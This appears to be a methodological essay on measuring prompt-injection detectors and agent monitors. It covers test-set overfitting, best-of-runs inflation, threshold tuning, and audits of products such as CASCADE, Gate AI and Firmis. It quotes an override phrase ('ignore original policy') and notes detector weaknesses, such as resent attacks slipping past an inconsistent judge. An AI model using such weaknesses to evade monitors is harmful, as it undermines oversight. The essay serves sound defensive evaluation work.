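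Together, three of these could raise the detection rate in the constructed example from 91.4% to 95.0%. Writing a rule that catches 20 of the 172 missed attacks would raise it to 92.4%. Relabelling 20 other misses as harmless would then raise it to 93.3%, and dropping the 50 multi-step attacks would bring it to 95.0%. The detector would be no better at catching new attacks, except any that match the new rule.

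Some of these changes are good engineering. A rule written for 20 missed attacks may well catch others, and some labels are wrong. But a tester can't measure how much a change helps on other data by rerunning the test set that prompted it. A tester who corrects labels should also check a random sample of all items, not only the ones that lowered the score.

### The best of ten runs

Even a tester who never looks at individual attacks can raise a detector's score by reporting only the best of several runs. Suppose the detector's true rate is 90% and each run uses 200 fresh attacks. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. A single run is about as likely to be too high as too low, but the best of ten independent runs averages about 93%, which is 1.54 standard errors above the true rate.

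Runs usually share one test set, which makes the effect smaller. A detector with fixed settings gives the same answers every time, so rerunning it gains nothing. The tester gains by running variants, such as copies trained from different random starting points. If the variants are equally good and their scores have a correlation of ρ, the expected best score is

90% + 2.1 × e × √(1 − ρ)

where e is the expected maximum of as many standard normal values as there are runs (0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten, 2.25 for fifty).

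| Runs | Independent | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.2% | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 93.3% | 92.3% | 91.0% |
| 50 | 94.8% | 93.4% | 91.5% |

The factor √(1 − ρ) follows from a statistical model that Yang and Chen use for language-model rankings in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026). They divide the chance error in a variant's score into a part shared with other variants and a part specific to that variant. Picking the highest score exploits only the specific part. For a provider claiming to beat a fixed competitor, they calculate that 27 correlated variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the correlation.

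The error the variants share remains, however. At ρ = 0.9, selection adds only about one point, but if the 200 attacks happen to be easy, all ten variants may score two points too high. More runs on the same attacks won't reveal that. A larger test set reduces both errors. With 2,000 attacks instead of 200, the best of ten independent runs would average about 91%.

The correlation between variants also depends on which score the tester uses to choose among them. In one family of models that Yang and Chen trained, the variants mostly got the same items right, and their correlation across all items was 0.90. For a score that averaged two benchmarks equally, the correlation was only 0.46, because the smaller benchmark had 8.6% of the items but produced 91% of the sampling variance. This estimate depends heavily on assumptions, since it rose to 0.92 when they resampled the larger benchmark by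 subject instead of by item. The unweighted mean of the four attack types in the constructed example has the same weakness, because the 50 multi-step attacks produce about 80% of its variance. A tester who picks the variant with the best mean is therefore largely picking the one that was lucky on those 50 attacks.

Even when nobody hides a run, a buyer who takes the top detector from a public ranking is choosing the best of many noisy results, so its score may be inflated. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect on 14 language-model benchmarks and found that the top score was between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points, and seven of the 13 new records in 2025 beat the previous one by less than that. To check the method, they ranked models on half of the tasks and rescored them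 on the other half. Their correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Few detector tests have more than a few hundred independent attacks, so a buyer should expect the winner of a close comparison to do somewhat worse in use than in the test.

### Making the choices before the test

The remedy starts with making every choice on a development set and keeping a held-out set for the final run. Rewordings of one attack should stay in the same set, or the held-out set will contain attacks that the tester has in effect already seen.

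A report should also disclose how the threshold was chosen. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* picks the threshold with the best F1 on validation data and uses it for every test set. But its detection rates at fixed false-positive rates come from the ROC curve, so they favour the detectors, as Liu's do. *Confidently Wrong* sets the threshold so that 1% of a set of harmless texts score above it, then fixes it before changing the attacks.

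The tester then writes an analysis plan and dates it before opening the held-out set. The plan specifies the data, the detector version, the threshold, the main score, the attack categories, the decision convention and the grounds for excluding items or runs. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format for AI evaluations, calls for a publicly verifiable, timestamped plan that sets the criteria for selecting and excluding tasks in advance. Posting the plan to a public registry or code repository gives it a date that the tester can't easily change. Researchers call this practice preregistration, and AI conferences and journals did not require it when *Reproducibility* (2025) reviewed it.

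*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that cheap reruns are a reason to write a plan in advance. When a rerun costs a dollar and takes half a minute, anyone can repeat the experiment, but a tester can also easily try settings until one works, and readers of the finished paper can't see that search. A dishonest tester can still write the plan after the run, but publishing a dated plan alongside the raw outputs makes that riskier, because other people can compare them.

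A held-out set provides independent evidence only once, because after the tester has seen which attacks the detector missed, any later version may owe part of its score to that knowledge. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that generates personalised content, shows how to handle this. The researchers fixed the data, scoring rules and stopping criteria, limited the number of changes to the system, and kept every failed attempt. After opening the formal test set, they could not tune on it and then present it as independent evidence.

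Writing new attacks for every release takes a lot of work. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a less demanding procedure for a team with several candidates left after tuning. The team freezes the list of candidates and takes a set of items not used in tuning. It splits the items at random many times, each time using one part to decide how much weight each candidate gets and the other part to score the result. The average score over the splits estimates how well the team's way of choosing works on new data, whereas the winning candidate's own score would be too optimistic.

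### Which runs a tester may drop

A log should list every run with its date, code version, settings, result and, if it was excluded, the reason. The log below is invented for the example.

| Run | Date (2026) | Data | Version, threshold | Detection / FPR | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 Feb | Development | 0.9, 0.50 | 93.1% / 2.2% | Threshold raised: too many false positives |
| 2 | 28 Feb | Development | 1.0, 0.62 | 91.9% / 1.0% | Version and threshold fixed |
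| 3 | 4 May | Held-out | 1.0, 0.62 | None | Excluded: server ran out of memory after 3,112 of 7,000 items |
| 4 | 4 May | Held-out | 1.0, 0.62 | 99.0% / – | Excluded: wrong input file, direct overrides only |
| 5 | 5 May | Held-out | 1.0, 0.62 | 91.4% / 1.0% | Reported |
| 6 | 7 May | Held-out | 1.1, 0.62 | 92.6% / 1.1% | Not a held-out result: new rule written after reading run 5's misses |

A good reason for dropping a run applies regardless of the run's score. The tester dropped run 4 because the wrong input file had invalidated the test, even though its score was the highest in the log. "The random seed was unlucky" fails this standard because nobody would give that reason for dropping a high score. "These attacks are unrealistic" also fails if the tester decides this after seeing which attacks the tool missed. A tester can also select a result without dropping any runs, by adding attacks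 and stopping as soon as the rate passes 95%.

A crash justifies discarding a run only if the test equipment caused it. If the detector fails on very long tool outputs, those failures are part of its performance, and an attacker could trigger them on purpose. The tester should score each one as a miss if the deployed system would let the unscreened text through, and as a flag if it would block the text.

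An outsider can't tell whether a developer has left runs out of a log. Having the test script record and number each run automatically helps, because a deletion then leaves a gap. *Confidently Wrong* has a public results log that records every run with its time and outcome, next to the exact version of the code. A stronger safeguard is for someone else to keep the held-out set and count how often the developer submits a detector.

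### Private runs on a chatbot leaderboard

A prominent dispute over selective publication concerns chatbot rankings, not detectors. Chatbot Arena shows users two anonymous answers, asks which is better, and calculates each model's score from the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants there in March 2025, before releasing Llama 4. A company could see the private scores and make only its preferred version public. The paper's conference abstract no longer names Meta, but adds that the provider's public model entered the rankings in second place.

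The size of the advantage is much less certain than the number of variants. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants in their main text, but about 100 points from testing 10 in their summary of findings. They also submitted two identical copies of one model to the real leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

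LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed these estimates in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to shrink towards zero as new votes arrive. It also noted that the simulation's result depends on how much spread Singh and colleagues assumed, and that the scores of the identical copies have overlapping confidence intervals. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, adds that the simulation mixes two effects. A company that tests several different models may find one that is really better, which is a proper use of a benchmark, or one that was just lucky.

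Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which submits models to the leaderboard, and LMArena runs it. The operators' criticism of the simulation is convincing. Their point about overlapping intervals is weaker, because choosing the highest scorer among equal models turns chance differences into an inflated score. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points for each copy. At that precision, the best of 27 identical copies with independent errors would score about 22 points too high until more votes came in.

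Singh and colleagues wanted the operators to publish every private score and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, companies may still test several variants and receive the results privately. The leaderboard marks a score as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after its release.

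This dispute doesn't show how often detector vendors select among runs. But the operators' best defence is that new votes gradually correct a lucky Arena score, and a vendor with a fixed list of attacks gets no such correction. A lucky score on 2,000 stored attacks stays on the product page until someone tests the detector on different ones.

### Firmis: 278 attacks from published flaws

Firmis Labs' *84% Detection on Novel Attacks* (2026) reports on the company's own monitor for coding agents. Firmis treats the 280 attacks and 99 harmless cases it had used in development as a regression set, which serves only to check that old rules still work. It bases its main claim on 278 other attacks that it calls novel, of which the monitor caught 234 (84.2%).

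Firmis deserves credit for that separation and for leaving weak categories in the total. The monitor caught 19.4% of supply-chain attacks, and Firmis says another of its products handles those, but it still counted them in the score. The monitor caught none of the injection attacks, so the 84% doesn't support a claim about prompt injection, however carefully Firmis chose the cases.

The claim that the cases were "novel" is harder to assess. They came from published CVEs, entries in a public catalogue of software flaws. Firmis says nobody saw the cases while developing the rules, but it gives no dates for either. Someone who had read the same CVEs could have written rules for those flaws without seeing a test case. Outsiders also can't check how the company turned the flaws into test cases, or how many cases each category contains.

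A second component gives each session a risk score. At a threshold of 0.15, it has a recall of 98.8% and a precision of 92.7% on a further 230 held-out cases. Firmis doesn't explain how it chose 0.15. It says the scorer doesn't appear to be overfitted because F1 is slightly higher on the held-out cases than on the full set, but choosing the threshold on the held-out cases would produce the same pattern. A precision of 92.7% also means that about 7% of the flags in this test were false alarms. The advertised 0% false-positive rate comes from a different test set, made up of ordinary coding tasks, and Firmis doesn't give its size in the post.

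Firmis plans to fix the gaps and score the monitor again on the same held-out sets so that the figures remain comparable. They would be comparable as regression results, but once developers have studied the missed cases, those cases are no longer unseen. Firmis could move them into its regression set and write new ones for the next headline figure.

### Gate AI: one threshold, then several

Ryle Goehausen and Marcus Sousa of Constellation Network published *Gate AI* alongside the company's announcement of the product. They criticise vendors who choose a new threshold for every benchmark, and they use one threshold for all 16 of their own benchmarks. At that threshold, the detector caught 95.4% of attacks with a 1.0% false-positive rate. At a more permissive threshold, it caught 98.9% with a 4.2% false-positive rate. Publishing both pairs of rates is good practice.

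*Gate AI* gives two accounts of how its stricter threshold was chosen. One describes a search on the same predictions that produce the headline score, and the other describes using validation data that excluded the scored items. The difference probably matters little. The published rates imply about 3,300 harmless items, so a threshold that flags exactly 1.0% of them would probably flag between 0.7% and 1.3% of new items of the same kind.

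The choice of data matters more. Gate was trained on four-fifths of the pooled benchmarks and scored on the rest. Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* (2026), the launch post, reports that F1 fell from 97.4% to 94.6% when each benchmark in turn was held out of training. The post also gives the number of benchmarks as 16 but lists 22, counting the three parts of one suite separately. Six of them, including InjecAgent and garak, have no row in the paper's results. They may be left over from an earlier draft, or the company may have scored and dropped them; a run log would show which.

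When comparing Gate with competitors, Goehausen and Sousa replace its single threshold with one that makes its false-positive rate on a benchmark equal the competitor's published rate. Matching the rates is reasonable, but they choose the new threshold on the same items they then score. They acknowledge that this is "double-dipping" and slightly overstates the result.

The overstatement may be more than slight on a small benchmark. With the single threshold, Gate's F1 on 125 BIPIA items is 80.2%, seventh of 16 systems. Re-tuning the threshold to give no false positives on those items raises F1 to 91.9%, above the best competitor's 88.0%. A threshold set just above the highest-scoring harmless item in such a small set could easily produce false positives on the next few hundred harmless items.

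The paper also selects which of these results to print. In the column comparing Gate with the best competitors, it includes a matched result only if re-tuning raises Gate's score, and omits the line if every possible match would lower it. A separate column for Lakera Guard, a commercial rival, has no such filter and includes a case where re-tuning lowers Gate's F1 from 90.8% to 88.7%.

Only two of the seven benchmarks in that column are true matches, although the launch post presents all seven as matched. On three, Lakera's false-positive rate was unavailable, so Gate ran at an assumed 1%, and on the other two the paper uses Gate's ordinary threshold. One true match is ilion-bench, where Gate leads 83.9% to 80.9% when both detectors flag 29.5% of harmless items. Gate's F1 on that benchmark is 74.6% at the single threshold the paper recommends.

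Finally, the paper explains that the deployed version has had further training on internal data and may perform differently from the tested model, although the launch post describes the results as "the numbers a buyer can ship with". Together, the two documents are reasonable evidence that the tested model does well on data like its training data, but they don't establish that a customer would do better with Gate than with Lakera.

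### Tuning one side of a comparison

Goehausen and Sousa took competitors' results from other papers without rerunning them, so Gate had training and threshold adjustments on these benchmarks that its competitors may not have had. Unequal tuning more commonly occurs when developers adjust their own detector to the test material and run the others at default settings.

Suppose two detectors each catch 91% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1% and 75% at a rate of 0.1%. The developer of one sets its threshold for a 1% rate and runs the rival at its default, which gives 0.1%. A table of detection rates would show the developer's detector 16 points ahead, entirely because of the thresholds. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* found that F1 at a fixed threshold has the same weakness.

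*PIDS-Bench* shows how to disclose such a difference. The researchers tuned their own detectors by trying thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002 on validation data and keeping the one with the best F1. They left the existing detectors at the default of 0.5. They disclose this and compare F1, recall and false-positive rates only within each group. The wide F1 gap between DeBERTa-v3 and Prompt Guard 2 therefore doesn't measure how much better one is than the other. AUROC removes the effect of the threshold, but DeBERTa-v3 still has the advantage of training on the benchmark's data.

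A fairer test gives every detector the same development data and the same number of settings to try, and its log includes the competitors' runs. Some buyers never adjust a product, so results at default settings are also useful, provided the table includes them for every detector, including the developer's own. If a closed service returns only "flagged" or "not flagged", the tester has no threshold to tune. The tester can instead use development data to adjust the other detectors' thresholds to match the service's false-positive rate, then compare all the detectors on held-out data.

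The tuned results also have to come from items that were not used for tuning. When Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models, scoring the tuned prompts on separate items changed some of the conclusions about whether tuning had beaten the default.

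## Publishing what others need to reproduce the number

Readers can check a result by recomputing the figures from the tester's stored decisions, rerunning the same detector on the same data, or retesting the detector on new data. Each check finds different errors and requires different files. Without those files, readers have to take the result on trust, even if the tester discloses the threshold, the tuning and every dropped run.

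| Check | What an outsider needs | Errors it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute | The label and decision for every test item | Wrong arithmetic, an unstated decision convention, missing items | Decisions that came from another version or other settings |
| Rerun | The detector, the test data and the exact settings | Undisclosed settings, unstable decisions, a result credited to the wrong system | Training on the test data, unrealistic test data |
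| Retest | The detector, new attacks and new harmless inputs | A score that holds only on the original data | The reason why the two scores differ |

Recomputing a score from a tool's saved output takes seconds and doesn't require access to the detector. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), a study of tools that look for flaws in program code, comes with an archive of what the tools reported, a checksum for each file, and the scoring program. Running that program on the archive reproduces all 180 run scores exactly. This confirms the arithmetic, but not whether the 20 test applications resemble a customer's code.

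A rerun tests whether the described system produces the stored decisions. In the constructed example, a detector with no random element should flag the same 1,828 attacks and 50 harmless outputs. The comparison has to be item by item, because a changed detector could miss 30 attacks it had caught, catch 30 others, and still score 91.4%. Even a perfect match is no evidence that the data was sound. If the detector had trained on 240 of the attacks, it would have the same advantage in the rerun.

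Suppose an outsider then writes 500 new attacks and the detector catches 430 of them, or 86.0%. The rate is 5.4 points lower because the new set contains more of the hard types. It has 240 direct overrides, 125 encoded attacks, 105 hidden instructions and 30 multi-step attacks, and at the original rate for each type, the detector would have caught about 428. The outsider can work this out only because the tester published results by type. Without them, the detector would look overfitted, since chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large.

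### What goes in the package

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş released a package of this kind for CASCADE, their detector for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The package is on Zenodo, a public research archive.

| Part | In the CASCADE package | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Code version | The identifier of one saved state of the code | Testing a later version by mistake |
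| Test data | 5,000 records and the file's SHA-256 hash | Using an edited copy of the data |
| Model versions | The exact revision of each model | Downloading a newer model under the same name |
| Settings | Library versions, documented thresholds, the reviewing model's temperature | Guessing at defaults |
| Per-record output | One record per item for each configuration | Having to trust the totals |
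| Scripts | Programs that recalculate the published counts and percentages | Copying errors |

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, so readers can use it to confirm that they have the same 5,000 records. A model needs the same kind of identifier. CASCADE's settings list its reviewing model as "llama3:latest", but that label can later point to a different file, so only the accompanying digest identifies the file that ran.

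The per-record output is the most useful part. Three invented records from the constructed example might look like this:

| Item | Derived from | Position in run | Label | Type | Score | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-0412 | A-0007 | 1,893 | Attack | Hidden instruction | 0.58 | 0.62 | Allow |
| H-2210 | – | 1,894 | Harmless | – | 0.71 | 0.62 | Block |
| A-0413 | – | 1,895 | Attack | Encoded text | 0.94 | 0.62 | Block |

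Readers can apply a different threshold to the score column. At 0.55 the detector would catch the first attack, and readers can count how many more harmless outputs it would block.

The scripts should stop with an error if a result differs from the published figure. In Python, the check on the two main counts takes a few lines:

```
import pandas as pd
r = pd.read_csv("decisions.csv")
attack = r["label"] == "Attack"
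flagged = r["decision"] != "Allow"
assert (attack & flagged).sum() == 1828
assert (~attack & flagged).sum() == 50
```

The fourth line sets which decisions count as detections. If a product can also send an input to review, replacing `!= "Allow"` with `== "Block"` stops counting those referrals as detections, and the script will fail if the published figure included them.

### A result record that software can compare

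Software can also check whether two published scores are comparable, if testers enter them in a fixed format. mozilla.ai maintains a programming library that gives developers one interface to many detectors, and it describes such a format in *Benchmarks & Model Cards*. Its sample record contains these entries:

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Detector and category | deepset, prompt injection |
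| Value | 0.91 |
| Source | Published, with the address of the model's page |
| Dataset | deepset-prompt-injections |
| Dataset revision | Test |
| Label mapping | Injection counts as positive |
| Metric | F1 |
| Threshold policy | F1 at 0.5 |
| Harness (the program that ran the test) | Taken from the developer's model card |
| Contamination | Yes, because the detector trained on this dataset |

The six fields from "dataset" to "harness" form the "comparison cohort". The software treats two scores as comparable only if all six match, so it can't rank an AUROC against an F1. It shows a missing score as a dash, not 0. Agent Threat Rules would have avoided reporting "0.0%" false-positive rates on attack-only collections if it had followed that rule. Contamination is not part of the cohort, so a score from a detector that trained on the test data can still appear beside an uncontaminated one,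 distinguished only by the contamination flag.

The format's usefulness also depends on what people enter. mozilla.ai's *Prompt Guard* page lists the company's own measurement of Prompt Guard 2 on NotInject, a false-positive rate of 0.0315789, and gives the dataset's revision as "unspecified". Two entries marked "unspecified" would match even if the dataset had changed between runs. The rate also can't come from all 339 NotInject sentences, because no whole number of false alarms out of 339 produces it. It equals 3 in 95, so the run must have scored 95, 190 or 285 items. A column for the number of items would have made this obvious, but the table doesn't have one.

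### CASCADE: one run, two sets of figures

CASCADE shows how much an outsider can learn from per-record output. The system screens requests in stages. Rules look for known attack patterns, and a semantic stage compares the text's meaning with 565 reference texts. A policy stage combines the results into a score and then allows the request, blocks it or sends it to a human. Llama 3, a general-purpose language model, can first review some of the requests that would go to a human.

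Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran three configurations on 3,479 attacks and 1,521 harmless records. Each pair in the table gives the detection rate, then the false-positive rate.

| Configuration | Review counts as flagged | Only a block counts | Sent to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 61.05% / 6.05% | 61.05% / 6.05% | 0% |
| Pipeline without Llama 3 | 94.77% / 11.70% | 0.80% / 1.51% | 68.5% |
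| Pipeline with Llama 3 | 94.77% / 11.70% | 42.28% / 4.73% | 38.6% |

Without Llama 3, the pipeline sends 3,424 of 5,000 requests to a human and blocks only 51, which is why the two conventions give such different detection rates. The convention also changes which configuration seems to handle harmless requests better. The rules alone have the lower false-positive rate in the first column of results, but they block 92 harmless requests outright, compared with 23 for the pipeline.

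Adding Llama 3 does not change the first pair of figures, because the model moved 1,492 requests from the human's queue to the blocked group, and both outcomes count as flags. Of those requests, 49 were harmless. The model reviewed about a third of all requests, at an average of 2.5 seconds each, and slowed the system from 83.6 requests a second to 1.2.

Llama 3 judged 90 requests not malicious, but the policy stage ignored those verdicts, so Llama 3 never cleared a request. Following the verdicts would have removed 57 false positives and let 33 more attacks through, for a false-positive rate of 8.0% and a detection rate of 93.8%. A reader who saw only the published totals might have concluded that Llama 3 couldn't tell malicious requests from benign ones.

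### Wrappers that reveal the label

About two-thirds of the CASCADE test data (3,281 records) consists of texts placed inside one of five fixed wrappers that imitate a tool call. Nearly all of these texts also appear in the data without a wrapper. Wrapping texts is a way to enlarge a small test collection, but here the wrapper alone shows whether a record is an attack. Four of the wrappers appear only on attacks and contain attack phrases of their own, such as "ignore original policy". The fifth is neutral and appears only on harmless texts.

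Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş therefore tested a rule that reads only the start of each record and flags it if it begins with one of the four attack wrappers. It caught 2,534 attacks (72.84%) with no false positives. CASCADE's 93-pattern rule engine, tested alone, caught 61.05% and had a false-positive rate of 6.05%. The wrapper rule would be useless in practice, but a real detector could get much of its score on this data by recognizing the same wrappers, and nobody could tell from the score.

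The same texts appear with and without wrappers, so the researchers could measure the wrappers' effect directly. Wrappers made both harmless texts and attacks easier to classify correctly. The share of harmless texts that the pipeline flagged fell from 21.15% without a wrapper to 3.21% with one, while the share of attacks it flagged rose from 86.00% to 97.99%.

On the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, the pipeline caught 85.84% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 21.13%. With 100,000 harmless outputs a day, that rate would produce about 21,000 false alarms, compared with 11,700 at the rate for the whole dataset. A test set can use wrappers without this problem if both classes get the same neutral wrappers and each record is linked to its source text.

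Of the semantic stage's 561 distinct reference texts, 412 also appear word for word in the test data. Removing the affected records slightly improved the results, to 94.94% detection and a false-positive rate of 9.94%. This doesn't show that the overlap was harmless, because nine in ten of the removed records had no wrapper and were therefore among the hardest.

Among attacks without wrappers, the pipeline caught 92.41% of those that matched a reference text and 83.18% of the others. The overlap may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups may differ in other ways. A tester who reports detection with and without overlapping items should compare the rates within each type of item, because a change in the mix of types can hide the higher detection rate on overlapping items.

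### A system that differed from its description

The 34-point difference in detection in the table of configurations does not measure what the later stages add to the rules, because the test script loaded two different rule engines from different files. The per-record output shows that the rules flagged 3,707 records inside the pipeline but 2,216 when tested alone.

The pipeline's rules alone would catch 83.53% of attacks and wrongly flag 52.66% of harmless records. The later stages therefore add only about 11 points of detection and mainly remove false alarms.

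The blocking rule also worked differently from its description. According to the documentation, the policy stage blocks any request whose score reaches 0.49. In the run without Llama 3, this rule blocked 24 of the first 48 requests and none of the other 4,952. The data included many exact duplicates, and the system blocked twelve attacks early in the run but sent them to a human when the same text appeared again.

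The likely explanation is in the code, where a calibration component supplies the thresholds for each request and uses different values until it has processed a minimum number of requests, 50 by default. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could not determine which behaviour was intended. So a buyer who tried CASCADE on a few dozen requests could see it block half of them, then find that it blocked almost nothing in use.

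The remaining 27 blocks came from a filter for the model's replies. The test had no replies, so the pipeline gave the filter the first 100 characters of each request instead. The filter blocked many requests containing words such as "password" or "token". Of the 27 requests it blocked, 23 were harmless, including a question about how to reset a forgotten password. All the false positives behind the 1.51% figure come from this filter, so that figure doesn't measure how well CASCADE recognises attacks.

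Even the review threshold was unclear. The code contained four candidates (0.36, 0.37, 0.42 and 0.49). The deployment files set it to 0.42, but the stored scores pointed to 0.36. Two adjustments in the code move certain scores to 0.05 or 0.02 below the threshold, so a threshold of 0.36 should produce some scores of exactly 0.31 and 0.34. The output has 158 scores of 0.31 and 88 of 0.34, and it has no clusters at the values the other candidates would have produced.

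The same method can't recover the blocking threshold, because CASCADE bases its final decision on a combined score and the run stored only the semantic score. Per-record output should therefore include the score and threshold used for the final decision, as well as the intermediate results.

### Corrections between versions

The first preprint on CASCADE presented 2,124 caught attacks and 92 false positives as the full system's results. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reran the code, they found the counts came from the rules alone. In their revision, they corrected the thresholds from 0.37 and 0.54 to 0.36 and 0.49, and the number of rule patterns from "over 100" to 93. They also withdrew the claim that CASCADE was better than other published systems, because they had not run any of those systems.

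The revision still credited the semantic stage with almost all the additional detection. A later version withdrew that claim too, after a comparison of individual records showed that there were two rule engines. The rerun had reproduced the totals without revealing the mistake. Because all versions of the paper describe the same system and data, anyone quoting a CASCADE figure needs to say which version it came from.

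### Ten items to report

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş turned their findings into a checklist for detectors with several stages. In paraphrase, a report should include:

1. How each outcome counts in the score, and how many inputs received each outcome.
2. The share of inputs that go to a human, and the share of blocked inputs that are attacks.
3. Results for each source of test data, with the proportion of items derived from other items.
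4. The score of a simple rule that reads only wrappers or other traces of how someone built the data.
5. The original of each derived item, and the decisions on both.
6. Duplicates and overlap with training or reference material, with results recalculated without them.
7. Evidence from individual records that the compared configurations share the same components, and that each stage received the right kind of input.
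8. Whether earlier inputs affect later decisions and, if so, what happens during warm-up and when an input repeats.
9. The output for each item, with the score and threshold behind the decision.
10. How the tester chose the threshold, and on which data.

The two researchers say none of this requires an additional experiment. That is nearly true, though the simple rule in item 4 does take a short script. A full report would also need to cover the attacker's effort and discarded runs, which the list omits.

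The evidence behind the list comes from one system and one dataset, so it can't show how common these faults are. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş were auditing their own work, which makes the unflattering findings more believable, but a rerun by someone else would be stronger evidence. They had developed CASCADE on the same 5,000 records, so even 85.84% is probably too high for new attacks.

Some labels are also wrong. The researchers read eight of the pipeline's false positives. One, which the source collection had labelled harmless, was a request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls.

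### Closed services

A tester can't include a hosted detector in a replication package, because the company runs it on its own servers. The company may also change it without notice, so a rerun in June could test a different product from the one that scored 91.4% in May. Outsiders can still recompute the figures if the tester stored every response. According to mozilla.ai's *Lakera Guard* page, that service reports whether it flagged a message and, on request, lists the result for each detector that the customer's policy ran. A tester should store these results with the date, the policy settings and any version number.

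The tester can check whether the detector changed during the test by sending the same few hundred randomly chosen items at the start and at the end. If 300 items all get the same decision both times, the rule of three puts the share of changed decisions below about 1%. Sending them again six months later shows whether the published figure still applies. If 40 of the 300 decisions have changed, it probably doesn't, even if nobody outside the company knows what is different. The tester has to keep the items private, or the company could tune its detector to them.

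### Judge models that give different answers

A language model acting as judge can give different answers to the same text. CASCADE's reviewing model ran at temperature 0, which makes a model always choose the most likely next word. The 1,628 requests it reviewed included 360 groups of identical texts, and the verdicts differed within 23 of those groups. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş had not set a random seed, but a seed should hardly matter at temperature 0. Small numerical differences between runs can change the model's choice when two words are almost equally likely, which may explain the different verdicts.

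Such a judge can have a stable detection rate even if many of its decisions change between runs. Suppose it answers at random on 120 of the 2,000 attacks in the constructed example and consistently on the rest. Two runs would give different verdicts on about 60 attacks, but their detection rates would usually differ by less than a percentage point. Anyone repeating the test should therefore allow for some changed decisions, and the original tester can show how many to expect by running the judge several times and publishing every verdict.

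The changed decisions also matter for security because an attacker can resend the same text. If the judge catches a particular attack nine times out of ten, it has an 88% chance of letting through at least one of 20 identical copies.

NIST, the US standards institute, uses several models as judges when it reviews records of AI behaviour, and found that combining their scores reduced the variability caused by a single judge's occasional errors. If three judges each err independently on 5% of runs for a given item, a majority vote is wrong 0.7% of the time, but if each is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time. Voting therefore makes the answers more consistent but doesn't help with attacks that usually fool the judges. Three judges also cost about three times as much as one.

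### Private test sets

Publishing the test data lets others rerun the test, but it also lets developers train on the data. Lakera, which sells a detector called Lakera Guard, keeps the data for its Prompt Injection Test (PINT) private for this reason. The first version has 3,007 English inputs, including attacks from public datasets and Lakera's own database, harmless texts that resemble attacks, ordinary chat messages and public documents. Anyone can download the testing code and use it on other data, but researchers and competitors have to ask Lakera for access to the inputs or to be included in the results.

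Lakera promises never to train its detector "directly" on these inputs, but the detector could still benefit indirectly. Some of the attacks come from the company's own database, which includes entries from Gandalf, its public prompt-injection game. If Lakera Guard learned from other attacks in that database, it has probably seen attacks much like the test items. Lakera's staff can also see which inputs their detector misses, while most competitors can't see this for theirs. PINT may therefore be fairer for comparing two of Lakera's competitors with each other than for comparing either with Lakera Guard.

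*The state of AI for security*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), introduces Deception Benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell exploitable code from code that only looks dangerous. AWS publishes all 14,822 samples but withholds the labels, so users run their system on the samples and send the predictions to AWS for scoring. The benchmark doesn't test prompt-injection detectors, but a test for them could use the same design.

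| | PINT | Deception Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs | Private | Public |
| Labels | Private | Private |
| Can outsiders judge whether the inputs resemble their own? | Only with Lakera's permission | Yes |
| Can developers search their training data for overlap? | Only with Lakera's permission | Yes |
| Main remaining risk | The operator's own product has an advantage | Developers label the samples themselves and train on them |

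AWS tries to reduce that last risk by mixing 5,127 unscored samples with the 9,695 it scores. A developer who paid people to label everything would waste about a third of the money. The unscored samples also make it harder to discover labels by changing predictions and watching the score. Changing one prediction on a scored sample alters accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points, which usually wouldn't show in a figure rounded to one decimal place. A developer could still change hundreds of predictions at a time, so the operator of such a test should limit how often each developer can submit.

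When labels are private, outsiders also have to trust the operator to get them right. AWS has several reviewers check each label independently, and it moves disputed samples to the unscored group instead of relabelling them. People checked 100 random scored samples and found no errors, but by the rule of three, up to about 3% of the labels could still be wrong. An error rate of 3% hardly matters for this benchmark, where models prompted directly flagged between 41% and 99% of the safe code, but it would be far too high for a test meant to measure a false-positive rate of 1%. Leaving disputed samples unscored may also exclude the cases that people find hardest, which occur in real work too.

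The benchmark's error rates don't carry over to ordinary code. While building the benchmark, AWS tested each sample on leading models and made it harder if the models classified it correctly, so it contains only hard cases. Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* adds that AWS tested general-purpose models with a single prompt, so the results don't directly measure complete security products.

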